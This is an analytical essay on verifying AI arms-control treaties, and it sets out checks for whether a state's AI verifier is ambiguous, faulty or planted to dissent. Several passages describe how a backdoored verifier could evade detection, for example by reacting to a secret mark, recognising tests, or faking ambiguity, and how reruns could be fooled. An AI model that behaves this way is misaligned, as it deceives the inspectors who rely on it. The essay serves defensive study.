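Arms inspectors have often settled questions with an instrument. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by their neutron signatures, and any trained expert could check the result. Fujimoto and Benz say that methods for reading the inner workings of neural networks don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept. A treaty body would therefore have to test an AI verifier from outside, by changing its input and seeing whether the verdict changes.

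In another version of the dispute over the nine days of fine-tuning at one of state B's inference sites, three language models, serving as verifiers for states A, B and C, read the logs and the clause. A's and C's verifiers put the probability of a violation at 0.95, while B's puts it at 0.05.

Somebody may have altered state B's program while it ran, which inspectors can test by rerunning it. If nobody did, the dissent may come from an ambiguous rule, a faulty verifier or a planted dissenter. These causes predict different results in four further checks:

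| Check on state B's verifier | Ambiguous rule | Faulty verifier | Planted dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the rule in each reading | Dissent disappears | Dissent usually remains | Dissent usually remains |
| Add control cases | Passes | Makes too many errors | Passes |
| Swap the parties' names | Same verdict | Same verdict | Verdict may flip |
| Compare cases that affect state B with similar neutral ones | Similar rates of dissent | Similar rates, unless state B's sites are unfamiliar | More dissent where state B has a stake |

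### Rerunning the same model

Before the treaty takes effect, each state would deposit a copy of its verifier, including the weights, the code and the settings. In a dispute, inspectors would give the deposited copy the same input and compare the outputs. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar check for data centres, in which inspectors rerun part of the declared work at a site that all parties trust not to leak secrets, though they think such a site would be hard to set up. Rerunning a verdict is much easier because it takes only seconds or minutes of computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes small clusters of chips that both sides can physically secure, and one of these should be enough.

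If the outputs differ, the cause may be tampering or rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums into parts, and the order of the additions can depend on the chip, the software and the number of requests the chip is handling at once.

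Baker and colleagues outline options for controlling this variation. A treaty could require strict 32-bit arithmetic, which gave identical decisions on three processors in Zhang and Chu's audit. Otherwise, inspectors could measure the noise by running the deposited copy on several hundred old cases with every permitted combination of chip and software. Any difference larger than this noise in a disputed case would need another explanation.

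Verifiers that write reports need a different comparison. Each word a language model writes depends on the words before it, so a tiny rounding difference can change one word and then everything after it, even when both runs are honest. Inspectors could give the deposited copy the original report and check the probability it assigns to each word. If rounding were the only difference, almost every word would have a high probability, and the exceptions would be near ties between possible words. A different model, or the same model with hidden instructions, would more often choose words to which the copy assigns a low probability.

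The direction of the differences matters too. Suppose reruns reverse 12 verdicts about state B's sites, all of which had originally cleared state B. If rounding were equally likely to flip a verdict either way, this would happen about one time in 4,000. But heavy compression can shift many scores in the same direction, so inspectors should first check which number format the original run used.

State B could also run its verifier on different logs from the ones it filed. Baker and colleagues list a related open problem, how to detect code and data designed to fool a partial rerun. For verdicts, the organisers could avoid the problem by supplying the input themselves and keeping a copy.

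State B may refuse to deposit its verifier. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could presume a violation from a refusal to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. But Daley argues that every additional measure of assurance may expose valuable information, and a deposited verifier could reveal which disguises it fails to detect, so an honest state could have good reason to refuse. It would be fairer to accept a verdict only from a verifier whose maker has deposited a copy.

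If the rerun reproduces the 0.05, the inspectors can largely rule out that somebody altered the program while it ran, but the result doesn't help with the other causes. A backdoor, for example, is part of the deposited weights, so the copy would give the same verdict.

### Restating the rule

If the dispute is only about the meaning of "training", it should disappear in the restatement test, once all three verifiers use the same definition.

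State B could prepare for this check by designing its verifier to dissent on the clause as written but agree with the others whenever the question defines the term. The dispute would then appear to come from the clause's ambiguity, and state B could go on fine-tuning while the lawyers negotiated. The trick would stop working once the parties adopted the broad definition. Until then, inspectors could check how the verifier had applied the undefined term to other states. If it had called fine-tuning a violation at state A's sites, ambiguity alone would not explain its verdict on state B.

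### How many control cases

Control cases, like the known samples that the OPCW hides among real ones, show how often a verifier errs. A verifier with an error rate *e* gets *n* of them all right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the organisers need

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e)

| Error rate | Control cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

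The number is roughly 3 divided by the error rate.

One error is not enough to reject a verifier, because even a verifier with a 1% error rate would make at least one error in 59 cases about 45% of the time. The organisers could instead use 181 control cases and tolerate up to four errors. A verifier with a 5% error rate would then fail about 95% of the time, and one with a 1% error rate would pass about 96% of the time.

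These figures assume that the verifier errs as often on control cases as on real ones. That may not hold for a verifier planted to dissent, or for one that errs only on an unusual chip.

Organisers can make planted dissent harder by basing control cases on state B's own activity. Suppose the treaty allows state B to train models at some sites, and inspectors have watched a training run at one of them. The inspectors could edit the logs so that the run seems to have taken place at an inference site, where it would be a violation. A verifier that always clears state B would then give an answer the organisers know is wrong. The edit would have to be convincing, and the method wouldn't expose a verifier that dissents only when it sees a secret mark, if state B leaves that mark out of its lawful runs.

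### Swapping the names

When inspectors swap the name of the accused state in the logs, they should try two other names instead of one, to learn whether the verifier protects state B or is hostile to state A. The figures below are invented probabilities of a violation:

| State named in the logs | Impartial verifier | Verifier that protects state B | Verifier that is hostile to state A |
|---|---|---|---|
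| B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| A | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The impartial verifier may be wrong about the clause, but it makes the same mistake about everyone.

State A's verifier should take the same test. If it clears the fine-tuning when state A's name is in the logs, its original accusation is no more reliable than state B's denial. Inspectors should also run each version several times, since a verifier whose output is close to 0.5 may change its verdict by chance.

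Changing only the state's name is not enough, because logs may also contain company names, time zones, chip models and the language of the engineers' comments. If these stay unchanged, a planted dissenter can still recognise state B. An honest verifier may also give a different verdict, because a site labelled as state A's but using state B's chips looks like a forgery.

The swap shows that a verdict depends on who is accused, but not why. A flipped verdict can have other innocent causes. The treaty may give the two states different rights, such as an exemption for state A's medical models. The verifier may also have learned an unintended bias from newspapers and official documents that describe state A as a habitual cheat.

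Models can sometimes recognise a test, so a planted dissenter might behave well on control cases and when names are swapped. Passing either check is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it seems.

### Dissent where the sponsor has a stake

Swapping names doesn't work for verifiers that read power recordings, because the recordings contain no names. For any type of verifier, though, inspectors can compare how often it dissents when the verdict affects its sponsor and when it doesn't. They would match each case from state B with a case from a neutral state, keeping the chip type, activity and recording length the same.

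Suppose state B's verifier dissents from the other two on 12 of 100 cases from state B and on 2 of 100 matched neutral cases. If the 14 dissents were scattered at random over the 200 cases, 12 or more would fall on state B's cases about once in 200 times. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but several innocent ones remain:

- State B's verifier may have learned from many recordings of state B's sites and be right where the others are wrong.
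- State A may have nominated the most doubtful cases from state B for review, so that even honest verifiers would disagree more often about them.
- State B may do more fine-tuning than other states, and its lawyers may sincerely read the clause more narrowly.
- State A's verifier may be too harsh on state B. A count of disagreements between two verifiers is the same whether one is too lenient or the other too harsh, so inspectors need the third state's verifier for comparison.

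Site visits to a sample of the disputed cases would help most. If state B's verifier proved right in most of them, its dissents would be a reason to correct the others.

Good matches may be hard to find. According to TechRadar, Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips as China tries to develop its own. If one state's data centres used chips that no neutral state had, inspectors couldn't separate the sponsor's effect from the chip's.

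The comparison also can't detect rare dissent. Inspectors would need about 3,800 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level. A dissenter that hides one violation a year would never show up in these counts.

### Combining the results

No single check is decisive, but inspectors can combine them with Bayes' rule. They start with a prior probability for each cause and multiply it by the likelihood of each check's result, which is the probability of seeing that result if that cause were true. They then divide each of the three products by their sum so that the results add up to 100%.

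The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the rerun reproduced state B's verdict, and experience suggests that 90% of such dissents come from ambiguity, 8% from a faulty verifier and 2% from a planted dissenter. The inspectors then find that state B's verifier still dissents after they restate the rule, passes its control cases, and dissents only on cases where state B has a stake.

| | Ambiguity | Fault | Planted dissenter |
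|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Likelihood that the dissent survives restatement | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Likelihood that the verifier passes its controls | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Likelihood that it dissents only over its sponsor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Product | 0.04275 | 0.0032 | 0.0171 |
| Probability after the three checks | 68% | 5% | 27% |

The likelihood of 0.5 for ambiguity and for fault allows for the innocent reasons why dissent might be limited to the sponsor's cases.

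After the restatement alone, the probabilities would be 52% for ambiguity, 37% for a fault and 11% for a planted dissenter. The control cases then nearly rule out a fault, which makes the other two causes more likely. Although restating the rule didn't end the dispute, ambiguity is still the best explanation after all three checks because it was so much more common than the other causes to begin with.

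The inspectors then swap the names, and the verdict flips. Suppose the probability of a flip is 0.02 under ambiguity, 0.05 under a fault and 0.6 with a planted dissenter. The probability of a planted dissenter then rises from 27% to 91%, and that of ambiguity falls to 8%. If the verdict had stayed the same, the probability of a planted dissenter would have fallen only to 13%, because a planted dissenter that reacts to something other than names wouldn't change its verdict either.

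### The independence assumption

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the checks' results are independent once the cause is fixed, which can easily be false. A verifier that learned from its own country's newspapers to trust state B would dissent mainly on state B's cases, and would also change its verdict when the names changed. Both results would come from the same bias, so counting them as separate evidence would exaggerate the case for a planted dissenter.

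One remedy is to treat unintended bias as a fourth cause. Suppose its prior is 2%, which lowers the prior for ambiguity from 90% to 88%, and a biased verifier behaves exactly like a planted one in all four checks. The probability of a planted dissenter then falls from 91% to 48%, the same as for unintended bias. The four checks can't separate these two causes, however many cases the inspectors use.

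Other evidence might help distinguish absorbed bias from tampering. A model that absorbed its bias from national sources would probably show it on other subjects too, such as trade or border disputes, whereas a model planted to dissent would only need to favour state B in treaty cases. Inspectors could also ask for the training data, remove the names from it, train a new copy and see whether the bias disappears. If it did, the bias probably came from what the data said about each state, though somebody might have written that data to create the bias.

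### Whose figures to use

Rival states would probably disagree on the priors. Suppose state C sets the prior for a planted dissenter at 0.2%, a tenth of the inspectors' figure, and adds the difference to the prior for ambiguity. The same four results then give a 50% probability that the dissenter was planted, instead of 91%, although both calculations are correct.

The inspectors could therefore publish the strength of the evidence and let each government apply its own priors. In the example with three causes, the four results taken together are 540 times as likely with a planted dissenter as with an ambiguous rule. A government that thought an ambiguous rule was 45 times as likely as a planted dissenter before seeing the results would conclude that a planted dissenter was now 12 times as likely as an ambiguous rule.

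The states could measure the likelihoods instead of assuming them. They could build some verifiers with planted dissent, some with ordinary faults and some that are honest but read the rule differently, then run all the checks on each. If 19 of 20 verifiers with planted dissent still dissented after the restatement, that would support the figure of 0.95. The estimate would hold only for the kinds of dissenter the builders thought of, and neither state would want to reveal its best method of planting dissent.

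Daley recommends joint testing of this sort before governments commit to treaty positions, and cites a group of scientists who spent two decades testing ideas that the nuclear test-ban treaty later adopted. He argues that AI verification would need much shorter testing cycles and could begin with imperfect checks. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems came after weaker ones.

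Even if governments agreed on the figures, they would have to decide how much suspicion justifies a site visit or a public accusation. At 27%, a visit seems reasonable but an accusation doesn't. At 91%, about one accusation in eleven would still be false. These thresholds depend on how much harm each mistake would do, which the states will judge differently.

Daley describes a similar disagreement from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the parties needed on-site inspections. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three a year, and Washington wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical expert, and each reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty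 signed later that year did not cover underground tests.
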